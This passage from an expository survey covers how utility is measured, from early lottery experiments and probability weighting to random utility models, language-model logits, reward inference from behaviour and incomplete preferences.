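The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran the first experiment to measure utility with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory at Harvard in 1949. They published the results as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Moscati (2016) describes the design in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen received a dollar per session to gamble with. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and a sum of money between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A subject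 could refuse the gamble or roll five dice, winning the money if the roll beat the hand and losing 5 cents if it didn't. The experimenters told everyone the odds.

Subjects often accepted a gamble on one occasion and refused the same gamble on another. Mosteller and Nogee therefore counted a subject as indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble when he accepted it half the time. They took this idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone's work on how people compare stimuli such as lights.

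They set the utility of refusing at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If a subject is indifferent when the prize is M and the chance of winning is p, then

p·u(M) − (1−p) = 0, so u(M) = (1−p)/p.

Subjects could beat one hand 33.22% of the time, so the odds against winning were 0.6678/0.3322, or about 2. The prize that made a subject indifferent between betting on that hand and declining therefore had a utility of about 2. Seven hands, with chances of winning from 66.67% down to 0.98%, gave seven points on each subject's utility curve.

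The students' curves tended to flatten as the prize grew, which means the students avoided risk, while the guardsmen's tended to steepen. One student chose so erratically that the experimenters could not draw a curve. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated gambles involving two hands. The predictions were mostly in the right direction, but less accurate than the experimenters had hoped.

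The calculation assumes that the subjects' subjective probabilities matched the stated odds, but Ward Edwards found that the two differ among gamblers. When they differ, Moscati explains, each indifference gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the subjective probability, so the observer can't work out the utility from it.

### Probability and certainty equivalents disagree

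Suppose someone says that a 50% chance of $200, and otherwise nothing, is worth $80. Later the experimenter asks them what chance of $200 would be as good as $80 for certain. A consistent person answers 50%, since both questions concern indifference between the same two options.

*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) reports four experiments that used this two-stage test, covering gains and losses and both orders of questioning. All four found serious inconsistencies. Random error can bias such measurements, but not in the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker observed. Their preferred explanation is that a person asked for a probability treats the certain sum as already theirs. Winning the gamble then feels like a gain and losing it like a loss, and because losses weigh more heavily, the person demands a higher chance of winning.

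Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, used a simpler design and found a large difference between the methods. Half of 136 students chose between fixed gambles and certain sums that varied. The other half chose between fixed certain sums and gambles whose probabilities varied. The first group was almost risk neutral, while students in the second group were three to four times as likely to avoid risk. Another 76 students answered both kinds of question and showed the same difference.

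Sprenger was testing a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which people compare what they get with what they expected. Take a person with a straight-line utility for money who adds a dollar of satisfaction for each dollar above expectations and subtracts two for each dollar below. If this person expects $50 and considers a chance q of $100, winning is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and losing is worth 0 − 100 = −100. The person is indifferent when

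150q − 100(1−q) = 50,

so q is 0.6, and the probability-equivalent method gives $50 a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the same person instead expects an even chance of $100 or nothing, the model gives a certainty equivalent of exactly $50, and the curve comes out straight.

Careless answers may account for part of the difference. Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, offered villagers in Karnataka, India, 150 rupees for certain or a chance of 450 rupees. Among those who chose for real money, the average probability equivalent was 0.53, well above the 0.33 of a risk-neutral person. But the chances on the list ran from 0 to 1, so people who switched at random would average about 0.5 and also look risk averse. In a separate test, where random switching and a special liking for certainty predicted opposite results, the villagers' choices matched random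 switching. Vieider still found that lists with a fixed certain sum overstate risk aversion compared with lists that vary it, and attributed this to loss aversion, much as Hershey and Schoemaker did.

### Allais's choices and probability weighting

The two methods can also agree when both are wrong. If a person treats a stated 50% as 42%, the same distortion affects both answers, so the consistency test won't detect it.

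The best-known evidence that people don't simply average utilities using the stated chances is the pair of choices that Allais described. In a common version, the first choice is between

- A: $1 million for certain, and
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, and
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

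Many people choose A and D. If they maximise expected utility, choosing A means that

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0),

because an 89% chance of $1 million is common to both options and cancels. In the second choice an 89% chance of nothing cancels instead, and what remains is the same comparison, so choosing D requires the opposite inequality. No utility function of any shape fits both choices. Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility, made these choices himself when he first saw the problem and later decided that he had made a mistake.

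Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in the early 1980s, keeps the utility function but allows probabilities to count for more or less than their face value. A gamble that gives X with probability p and a smaller prize x otherwise is worth

w(p)·u(X) + (1 − w(p))·u(x),

where w is a weighting function that rises from 0 to 1. The worse prize receives whatever weight is left over. If both sides of a coin counted for 42% instead, a toss between $100 and $101 would be worth about $84 to someone with straight-line utility, less than its worst prize.

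Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1992 the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and estimated γ at 0.61, which turns 50% into 42%. It also makes the rise from 99% to certainty count for about 0.09, and the rise from 10% to 11% for only about 0.01. Compared with B, option A removes the last 1% risk of getting nothing. Compared with D, option C only raises the chance of winning something from 10% to 11%. People with these weights will choose A and D if $5 million has between about 1.05 and 1.47 times the utility of $1 million, with nothing at 0.

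Suppose an agent's utility for money is a straight line, but it treats a 50% chance as 42%. It values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $42. An analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that u(42) = 1/2, when the true midpoint is $50. The next two questions make the error worse. The agent values an even chance of $0 or $42 at $17.64 and an even chance of $42 or $100 at $66.36, so the analyst puts the quarter points at those values instead of $25 and $75. The resulting curve shows diminishing utility from each extra dollar, although each dollar is worth the same to this agent.

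The mistake occurs because the agent violates independence. It is indifferent between $42 and a 50% chance of $100, so under independence it should still be indifferent when both chances are halved, to a 50% chance of $42 and a 25% chance of $100. But it values the first gamble at $17.64 and the second, with Tversky and Kahneman's formula, at about $29.

The shape of the utility curve also depends on which probability the analyst uses. The same formula gives a one-in-three chance a weight of 0.34, so questions about that chance would make the agent's curve look almost straight. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) lists this dependence among the faults of the conventional methods and recommends comparing gambles with other gambles instead of with guaranteed sums.

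Researchers disagree about whether probability weighting explains the distortion. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility fits choices well when no option is certain or nearly certain, but fails near certainty for about 40% of subjects. They strongly reject the weighting function of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, and favour a model in which people simply like certainty. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, however, where each subject made 100 choices, rank-dependent utility described most subjects and expected utility nearly all the rest.

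### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a method that works even if the observer doesn't know how the agent weighs probabilities:

1. Choose an event, such as a coin landing heads, two side payments R > r, and a starting sum x₀.
2. Find the sum x₁ that makes the agent indifferent between "x₁ if heads, r if tails" and "x₀ if heads, R if tails".
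3. Replace x₀ with x₁ and find x₂ in the same way, and so on.

Each step measures how much extra money on heads makes up for a drop from R to r on tails. Because that drop is the same at every step, each increase in money must add the same utility.

Suppose u is the square root of money, the coin is fair, the side payments are $4 and $0, and the starting sum is $100. The first indifference gives

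½·√x₁ + ½·√0 = ½·√100 + ½·√4,

so √x₁ = 10 + 2 = 12, and x₁ is $144. The second gives √x₂ = 14, so x₂ is $196. The observer learns that $100, $144 and $196 are equally spaced in utility, and indeed their utilities are 10, 12 and 14. The steps in money grow from $44 to $52, which shows that the curve flattens.

If the agent gives heads a weight of 0.42, the first equation becomes

0.42·√x₁ + 0.58·√0 = 0.42·√100 + 0.58·√4,

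so √x₁ = 10 + 2·(0.58/0.42) ≈ 12.76, and x₁ is about $163. The next answer is about $241, with a utility of 15.52. Both answers have changed, but the steps are still equal, at 2.76 each. The weight affects the size of every step by the same factor, so it cancels when the observer compares them. A certainty-equivalent question would have misled the observer. This agent values an even chance of $100 or $196 at about $136, when the true midpoint in utility is $144.

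The weight cancels only if heads gives the better prize in every gamble or the worse prize in every gamble. The observer can ensure this by keeping both side payments below all the sums being measured, or both above them. If the observer started at $0 instead, still with side payments of $4 and $0, the same agent would answer $4 and then about $22.70. These amounts have utilities of 2 and 4.76, so the steps are 2 and 2.76. The steps are unequal because, in the first question, heads gave the worse prize in one gamble and the better prize in the other.

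The event doesn't have to be a coin toss, and the observer doesn't need to know its probability. In one of their experiments, Wakker and Deneffe asked students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. The number of years they would survive depended on both the disease and the operation. Four trade-off answers marked out four equal steps of utility, starting at six years, and the later questions used the top of the last step as the best outcome. The table shows the average answers of the 41 people in the final analysis, 20 of whom also gave probability equivalents.

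| Utility from the trade-off method | Trade-off answer | Certainty equivalent | Probability equivalent of the trade-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 0.875 |

Under expected utility, the two columns of years would match and the last column would repeat the first. The probability equivalents differ most from the prediction, and the lowest is more than double its predicted value. For money, the trade-off and certainty-equivalent curves did not differ significantly, but the probability equivalents were again too high. In the trade-off answers, utility is about as curved for years of life as for money, so an analyst using either of the other methods would have overstated how quickly extra years lose value.

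The trade-off method takes more questions, and people find it harder to compare two gambles than to compare a gamble with a certain sum. Each answer is also used in the next question, so a subject playing for real money could overstate x₁ to make the later gambles more valuable. Johnson and colleagues designed their system to prevent this kind of strategic answering.

### Small and large gambles

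Economists traditionally apply utility to a person's total wealth, and explain caution by saying that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem of 2000 showed that this can't explain caution about small bets. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives the reasoning. Suppose someone with wealth W turns down a coin toss to lose $10 or gain $11. Then

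u(W+11) − u(W) ≤ u(W) − u(W−10).

If a person with wealth W refuses an even-odds bet to gain $11 or lose $10, the eleven dollars above W are together worth no more to them than the ten below it. If each extra dollar is also worth no more than the last, the dollar at W+11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W−10. If the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least 1/11 with each $21 increase in wealth. After 43 steps, or about $900, a dollar is worth less than 2% of what it was at the start.

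The shrinking values of all further dollars then add up to at most 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231 times the value of a dollar at W, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than that. By Rabin's calculation, this person would turn down a coin toss that could lose them $100, no matter how much they could win.

The argument works even if the person refuses the small bet only below some level of wealth. If a cautious person turns down a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, then with $340,000 they would also turn down a toss to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet, though many people would refuse the first. Rabin concludes that a person who maximises the expected utility of wealth should be almost neutral towards risk in laboratory bets of a few dollars. On that view, the curves Mosteller and Nogee drew can't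 be pieces of a utility function for wealth.

The main reply comes from the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they accept that the problem affects the expected utility of wealth but argue that it doesn't affect the expected utility of income. The four axioms don't define what an outcome is, so an observer may treat outcomes as gains and losses. Rabin's argument depends on moving along a single curve as the person's wealth changes, which is impossible if the curve describes changes from wherever the person starts. Holt and Laury treat outcomes as changes in this way, and a single curve over winnings fits most of their average results from a few dollars to several hundred.

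The reply keeps the axioms but gives up what most economists wanted from them. Somebody who ends up with $10,100 may have gained or lost $100, and a utility function for changes can treat these differently even though the final wealth is the same. The measured curve then predicts choices from one starting point, and the observer needs a further assumption to apply it once the person is richer.

Rabin thinks loss aversion better explains caution about small bets. Probability weighting could also explain why someone refuses the $10 bet. With straight-line utility and a weight of 0.42 on winning, the bet is worth 0.42 × 11 − 0.58 × 10 = −$1.18, yet the same person would risk $100 for any gain above $138. But *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to other theories too, so abandoning expected utility does not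 always avoid the problem.

### What remains under rank-dependent utility

When outcomes vary finely, as money does, choices still determine u except for its zero and unit under rank-dependent utility. Ratios of utility differences are therefore still meaningful, and the trade-off method measures them correctly whether the agent maximises expected utility or weights probabilities. Once the observer has the curve, one certainty equivalent is enough to work out the weight the agent gives a probability. In the square-root example, the certainty equivalent of about $136 has a utility of 11.68, which is 42% of the way from 10 to 14, so the agent gives the even chance a weight of 0.42.

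But u alone no longer describes the agent's attitude to risk, because two agents with the same u can value the same gamble differently. The Arrow–Pratt measure still describes how sharply u bends, but the weighting function can add to the agent's caution or offset it. The observer needs to know both functions to predict choices between gambles.

The indifference probability also no longer equals the utility. If the traveller who required a 75% chance of Cardiff weighs probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula, that 75% gets a weight of only 0.57. The gain in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok is then about 1.3 times the gain from Bangkok to Cardiff, instead of three times.

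## Can other data replace choices between lotteries?

An observer can measure utility without offering any gambles if the agent's choices vary from one occasion to the next and the observer knows something about how they vary. How often the agent picks one option over another then shows how far apart their utilities are. Behaviour over time also gives some information about an agent's utility function, though it usually narrows it down less than choices between lotteries do.

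### Utility from inconsistent choices

Suppose the observer asks the traveller about the same pairs of cities on many occasions. She takes Cardiff over Bangkok 84% of the time, and Bangkok over Amsterdam 84% of the time. A random utility model explains this by adding a chance amount to each option whenever she chooses:

U(x) = u(x) + noise.

She takes whichever option has the higher total at that moment, and the observer wants to know u.

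Thurstone, whose work on comparing stimuli Mosteller and Nogee borrowed, proposed noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so U(x) − U(y) has mean u(x) − u(y) and variance σₓ² + σᵧ². The chance that this difference is above zero is

P(x over y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. If the noise is equally large for every option, the standard deviation of the difference can serve as the unit. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so Bangkok is one unit above Amsterdam, and Cardiff is one unit above Bangkok. Cardiff is then two units above Amsterdam, and since Φ(2) is about 0.98, the model predicts that she will take Cardiff over Amsterdam 98% of the time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a version of this model to the choices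 of language models.

The logit model uses noise with a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for u(x) − u(y). If the noise in x is t, the agent takes x when the noise in y is below t + d. Averaging over all values of t gives

P(x over y) = ∫ exp(−e^(−t−d)) · e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) dt.

Substituting s for e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, so

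P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The odds of taking x are therefore e^d to 1, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. A share of 84% means odds of 5.25 to 1, and each gap is again about one standard deviation of the noise (0.91). The odds for Cardiff over Amsterdam are 5.25², or about 27.6 to 1, which is a share of 96%.

### How much depends on the noise

The estimated size of a utility gap depends partly on the noise the observer assumes. If an agent chooses one option over another 84% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in a second pair, the second gap is 3.1 times the first in Thurstone's model and 4.2 times in the logit model.

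With enough options, the observer can drop the assumption of a particular curve. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu found conditions under which there is a utility function such that

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out these conditions. They assume that the agent always picks one of the two options and that no choice is certain. Three things must then hold:

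- If P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d), then P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d). Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition.
- If some option beats a with a probability of at least q, and another beats a with a probability of at most q, then some option beats a with a probability of exactly q.
- P(x over z) depends continuously on P(x over y) and P(y over z).

The resulting function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so it is cardinal. The quadruple condition comes from rearranging the inequality between utility differences, since u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) is equivalent to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

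Debreu's result still requires equal utility gaps to produce equal choice probabilities in every pair. That can fail when some pairs are easier to compare than others. The traveller would almost always take Cardiff with a free breakfast over Cardiff without one, though the breakfast matters little to her, yet she wavers between Cardiff and Bangkok. He and Natenzon (2023) study models in which the probability depends on the utility difference divided by a measure of how different the two options are. In such a model, an observer who assumes that equal probabilities mean equal gaps will overestimate how much she values the breakfast. The same problem arises in Thurstone's model if the noise is larger for some options than for others, as it can be in the version that Mazeika and colleagues used.

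An observer who assumes only that the noise averages zero can't even tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher utility. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* that an agent may choose x most of the time because its noisy utility is usually slightly higher than y's, while y's is occasionally much higher and has the higher average.

Their example is a choice between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The agent's utility for m dollars is m^α, and on each occasion α is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4. The agent takes the certain dollar 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. This example is less convincing than the general result because it depends on the unit of utility. The formula m^α always gives $1 a utility of 1. If we instead give $20 a utility of 1 for every α, none of the choices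 change, but the certain dollar has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. Averaging over an agent's changing tastes raises the same difficulty as adding up Ann's and Ben's utilities.

Assumptions about noise also affect which theory of choice seems to fit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which Buschena and Zilberman analysed the same set of choices in two ways. Alternatives to expected utility did better when they assumed that the noise was equally large across all the choices, but none improved on expected utility when they let the size of the noise vary.

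Response times can replace some of these assumptions. People generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If a larger momentary gap between the options always means a faster choice, then rare but large advantages for y would show up as quick choices of y. Under this assumption, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if x is chosen more often than y within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit, then x has at least as high a utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise.

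### What happens when the agent stops making mistakes

Choice frequencies measure the gaps only while the agent sometimes picks the worse option. If s is the size of the noise, the logit model becomes

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)).

When the noise level s is 1, a traveller whose scores for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 1 and 2 should take Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the figure is 99.99%, so an observer can easily tell the two sets of scores apart. When s is 0.05, even the first set predicts that the traveller will choose Bangkok only about once in 500 million choices, so no realistic number of questions would distinguish the two sets. With no noise at all, an observer can learn only the order of the cities.

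Psychologists who study perception had long known of this limit. Davidson and Marschak quote their rule that differences noticed equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Everybody takes six cents over five cents and thousands of dollars over nothing, but the two gaps are not the same size. Davidson and Marschak ran into this problem in a pilot study. People nearly always repeated their earlier choice when they saw the same pair of wagers again, possibly because they remembered it, so almost every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1.

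Choices between lotteries don't have this limitation, since the observer can vary the chances instead of waiting for mistakes.

### Whether the noise scale matches the lottery scale

The traveller picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 84% of the time and Cardiff over Bangkok 84% of the time, which puts Bangkok halfway between the other two on the noise scale. If that scale were also her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, she would be indifferent between Bangkok and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and would take each half the time. Her choices between cities don't imply this. If she still wants a 75% chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, she'll take Bangkok over the coin toss more than half the time.

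The missing assumption is that an even chance of x or z lies midway between x and z on the noise scale:

P(x over the toss) = P(the toss over z).

Davidson and Marschak prove that, when the options vary finely enough, a single function can describe both the choice frequencies and the even-chance gambles if and only if this condition and the quadruple condition both hold. The first has the same form as the midpoint condition that Bouyssou and Vansnick use for strength of preference, but it is easier to test because it concerns only how often the agent makes each choice.

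Their own experiment was less direct. Seventeen Stanford students each made 319 choices between even-chance wagers for small sums. Davidson and Marschak never repeated a pair, so that students could not rely on memory. This meant they could not estimate choice probabilities, so they counted cycles, in which a student took a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each student faced 76 sets of three choices that tested the ranking of wagers, and another 76 that tested the ranking of utility differences. Someone choosing at random would produce 19 cycles in 76 sets on average. A utility function of this kind implies the stricter of the two conditions they tested, under which they expected about 10.5 cycles. The students averaged 10.4 in the sets testing wagers and 10.7 in those testing utility differences.

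The prediction of 10.5 depends on an arbitrary assumption about how the underlying probabilities are distributed. The students also never chose between a wager and a guaranteed sum, so the experiment could not directly test whether a coin toss lies midway between its prizes.

### Noise and risk aversion

Economists who estimate risk aversion often assume that people maximise expected utility and that the same noise affects the expected utility of every gamble. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) shows that combining these assumptions can produce a wrong estimate of someone's risk aversion.

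Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. The utility of m dollars is again m^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is higher for more cautious people. Without noise, a person takes the gamble if r is below about 0.19. When choices are noisy, a more cautious person should take it less often. The table compares adding logit noise to expected utility with adding it to r.

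| r | Chance of taking the gamble, noise in utility | Chance of taking the gamble, noise in r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.32 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 43% | 2% |

In the middle column, the chance of taking the gamble falls until r reaches 0.75 and then rises again. An observer who sees someone take the gamble a third of the time can't tell whether r is 0.32 or 2. This happens because the scale of utility changes with r. As r grows, the formula assigns smaller numbers to every sum of money, so the difference between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same size, and the choice approaches a coin toss. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this reversal eventually happens, under this formula and another common one, for every pair of gambles that people rank differently depending on their risk aversion.

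They recommend adding the noise to r, which makes the chance fall steadily. Using choices from 253 people in an earlier experiment, they estimated an average r of 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75 with noise in r. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. But adding the noise to r gives zero probability to any choice that is not best under some value of r, so a single careless choice of a gamble that is worse in every respect would contradict the model.

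### Why a language model's logits are not automatically utilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then draws one with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is a setting called the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the logit model of random utility, with the logits in place of utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. With a human subject, the observer has to estimate u from choices. With a model whose weights are public, the observer can read the logits directly, and they still show the size of a gap when the temperature is so low that the model always gives the same answer.

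But these scores belong to labels such as "A" and "B" in a particular prompt. To treat them as utilities for the options, the observer has to assume that

u(label) = κ·V(option) + ζ,

where V is the utility, ζ may differ between prompts, and κ is the same positive number for all of them. A model could satisfy the formula for P(i) perfectly and still violate this assumption, because the formula applies to any set of scores whatsoever.

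Buchanan and Foster tested the assumption on twelve models by asking them to choose between investment portfolios. When A and B were the same portfolio, each label should have received half the probability, but in nine of the models one label received more than 95% on average. Swapping the labels and averaging can correct for this if the bias toward a label is constant. Even with that correction, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals changed the odds between those two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920, and 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Logits were supposed to add the sizes of the gaps between options, but these were much less stable than the models' rankings of the portfolios.

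All twelve models had to answer with a single token. A model that reasons in writing before it answers has no single logit gap, because its final scores depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

In problems with many steps, researchers usually describe an agent's goal with a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent maximises the expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring a reward function from an optimal policy.

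Many different rewards can fit even a perfect record of optimal behaviour. Suppose a courier chooses between three roads every morning and always takes the first. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three roads fit this behaviour, and so do rewards of 3, −1,000 and 2.99. The choices show which road the courier prefers, but they don't rank the other two.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set of alternatives. Assume that the observer knows every optimal action in every state. A reward function R₂ fits if and only if there is some function Ψ, giving each state a value, such that

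E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the optimal actions. In other words, the observer can give the states any values at all, choose rewards for the optimal actions that produce those values, and make every other action worse by any amount.

One group of alternatives, which Ng and two co-authors described in 1999, preserves more than the optimal actions. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward with

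R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions), the added terms cancel except for the first, so the total reward changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every trajectory from a given starting state, so it doesn't affect any choice between policies. Adding these terms is called potential shaping. It can make a reward function look very different, for instance by paying a courier to reach a bridge and taking the money back afterwards.

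An agent's behaviour is again more informative if the agent makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that if the probability of each action depends on its value through a logit formula, and the observer knows the size of the noise, only two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

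That second change matters only if the environment changes. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 100 and −98. If the first state later becomes 90% likely, the averages become 1 and 80.2. An observer who learned the wrong rewards could therefore predict behaviour perfectly in the original environment but badly in the new one.

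### What comparisons of trajectories add

The observer can show a person two trajectories and ask which is better, instead of watching an agent act. These comparisons can rank bad behaviour as well as good, including roads the courier never takes. But if the answers contain no errors, comparing whole trajectories may reveal only their order. When results depend on chance, that may not be enough to find the best policy, just as the traveller's ranking of the cities didn't determine whether she should take the coin toss.

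Either noise or lotteries can supply the missing information. With logit noise of a known size, comparisons between fragments of trajectories identify the reward for every possible step, because the observer can compare a single step with an empty fragment whose total is zero. Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories determine the trajectories' total rewards up to a positive affine transformation, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. These choices don't determine the reward function's unit, the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach, or any potential shaping that gives all starting states the same Φ.

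These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisy in exactly the assumed way. Choices also depend on beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a person comparing fragments of chess games. Someone who cares only about winning may prefer the fragment in which a player captures the queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win. An observer who ignores this expectation will conclude that the person values capturing queens for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add a term for the person's estimate of the future. They prove that, under their axioms, the observer can then recover a reward function that matches the person's goals even if the estimate is wrong.

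| Data | What the observer assumes | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between certain outcomes, without errors | Complete and transitive preferences | The order of the outcomes |
| Frequencies of choice | Only that noise averages zero | Nothing about utility, not even the order |
| Frequencies of choice | Equal gaps give equal probabilities, and Debreu's conditions hold | A noise-based utility, except for its zero and unit |
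| Frequencies of choice and response times | Larger gaps give faster choices | The order of two options, if one is ahead at every deadline |
| Choices between lotteries | The four axioms | Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, except for its zero and unit |
| A language model's logits | Nothing further | The odds of each answer to a given prompt |
| A language model's logits | Logits are utilities times a constant, plus a number for each prompt | Utility, except for its zero and unit |
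| All optimal actions in every state | The agent maximises expected total reward | Which actions are best, but not the sizes of the rewards |
| Noisy behaviour over time | Logit noise of known size | Rewards, up to potential shaping and shifts between the results of an action |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Higher totals are better | Between the order of the rewards and their ratios, depending on the environment |
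| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Logit noise of known size | The reward for every possible step |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The four axioms, with total reward as utility | Total reward of each possible trajectory, except for its zero and unit |

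## What can be recovered when preferences are incomplete?

If an agent's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function describes them fully, but a set of utility functions can. The agent regards one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility.

Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff is 60% or less, and prefers the gamble when it is 80% or more. Between 60% and 80%, she has a preferential gap. She isn't indifferent at any probability of Cardiff, so an observer who searched for an indifference point would only find out how she happens to pick inside the gap. From here on, we assume that the observer knows where the gaps are, which a single pick can't show.

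### One function that respects every preference

The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory for agents with incomplete preferences in his 1962 article "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom". He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a requirement of rationality.

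Aumann kept transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity. With finitely many outcomes, these guarantee a function u such that

if L ≻ M, then EU(L) > EU(M), and

if L ∼ M, then EU(L) = EU(M).

Unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these implications run only one way. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, any value for Bangkok strictly between 0.6 and 0.8 satisfies both conditions. If the observer chooses 0.7, Bangkok has a higher expected utility than a 55% chance of Cardiff, which matches the traveller's preference. But it also has a higher expected utility than a 65% chance, where she has no preference, and the observer can't tell the two cases apart from the utilities alone. Another observer could choose 0.65, which respects her preferences just as well. No change of zero and unit turns one of these functions into the other, so Aumann's function is not unique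 in the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern's is.

Such a function can still help her choose. She never prefers another lottery on a menu to the one with the highest expected utility, because any lottery she preferred would have a higher expected utility. But if the menu contains Bangkok and a 70% chance of Cardiff, an adviser who sets Bangkok's utility at 0.65 would recommend the gamble and an adviser who sets it at 0.75 would recommend Bangkok, even though she prefers neither option to the other.

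### A set of functions

In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) use a set of utility functions to represent both the preferences and the gaps in them. They keep transitivity and independence, and they require every lottery to be at least as good as itself. The continuity axiom has to change, because the earlier version guaranteed an exact point of indifference. Under the new version, if Lₙ ≽ Mₙ for every n, and Lₙ and Mₙ converge to L and M, then L ≽ M. Since the traveller prefers Bangkok to a 59% chance of Cardiff, a 59.9% chance, a 59.99% chance and so on, she must regard Bangkok as at least as good as a 60% chance.

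Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

A multi-utility representation describes an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers L to M if every function gives L at least as much expected utility as M and at least one gives L more. It is indifferent if every function gives them the same expected utility, and it has a preferential gap if one function gives L more and another gives M more.

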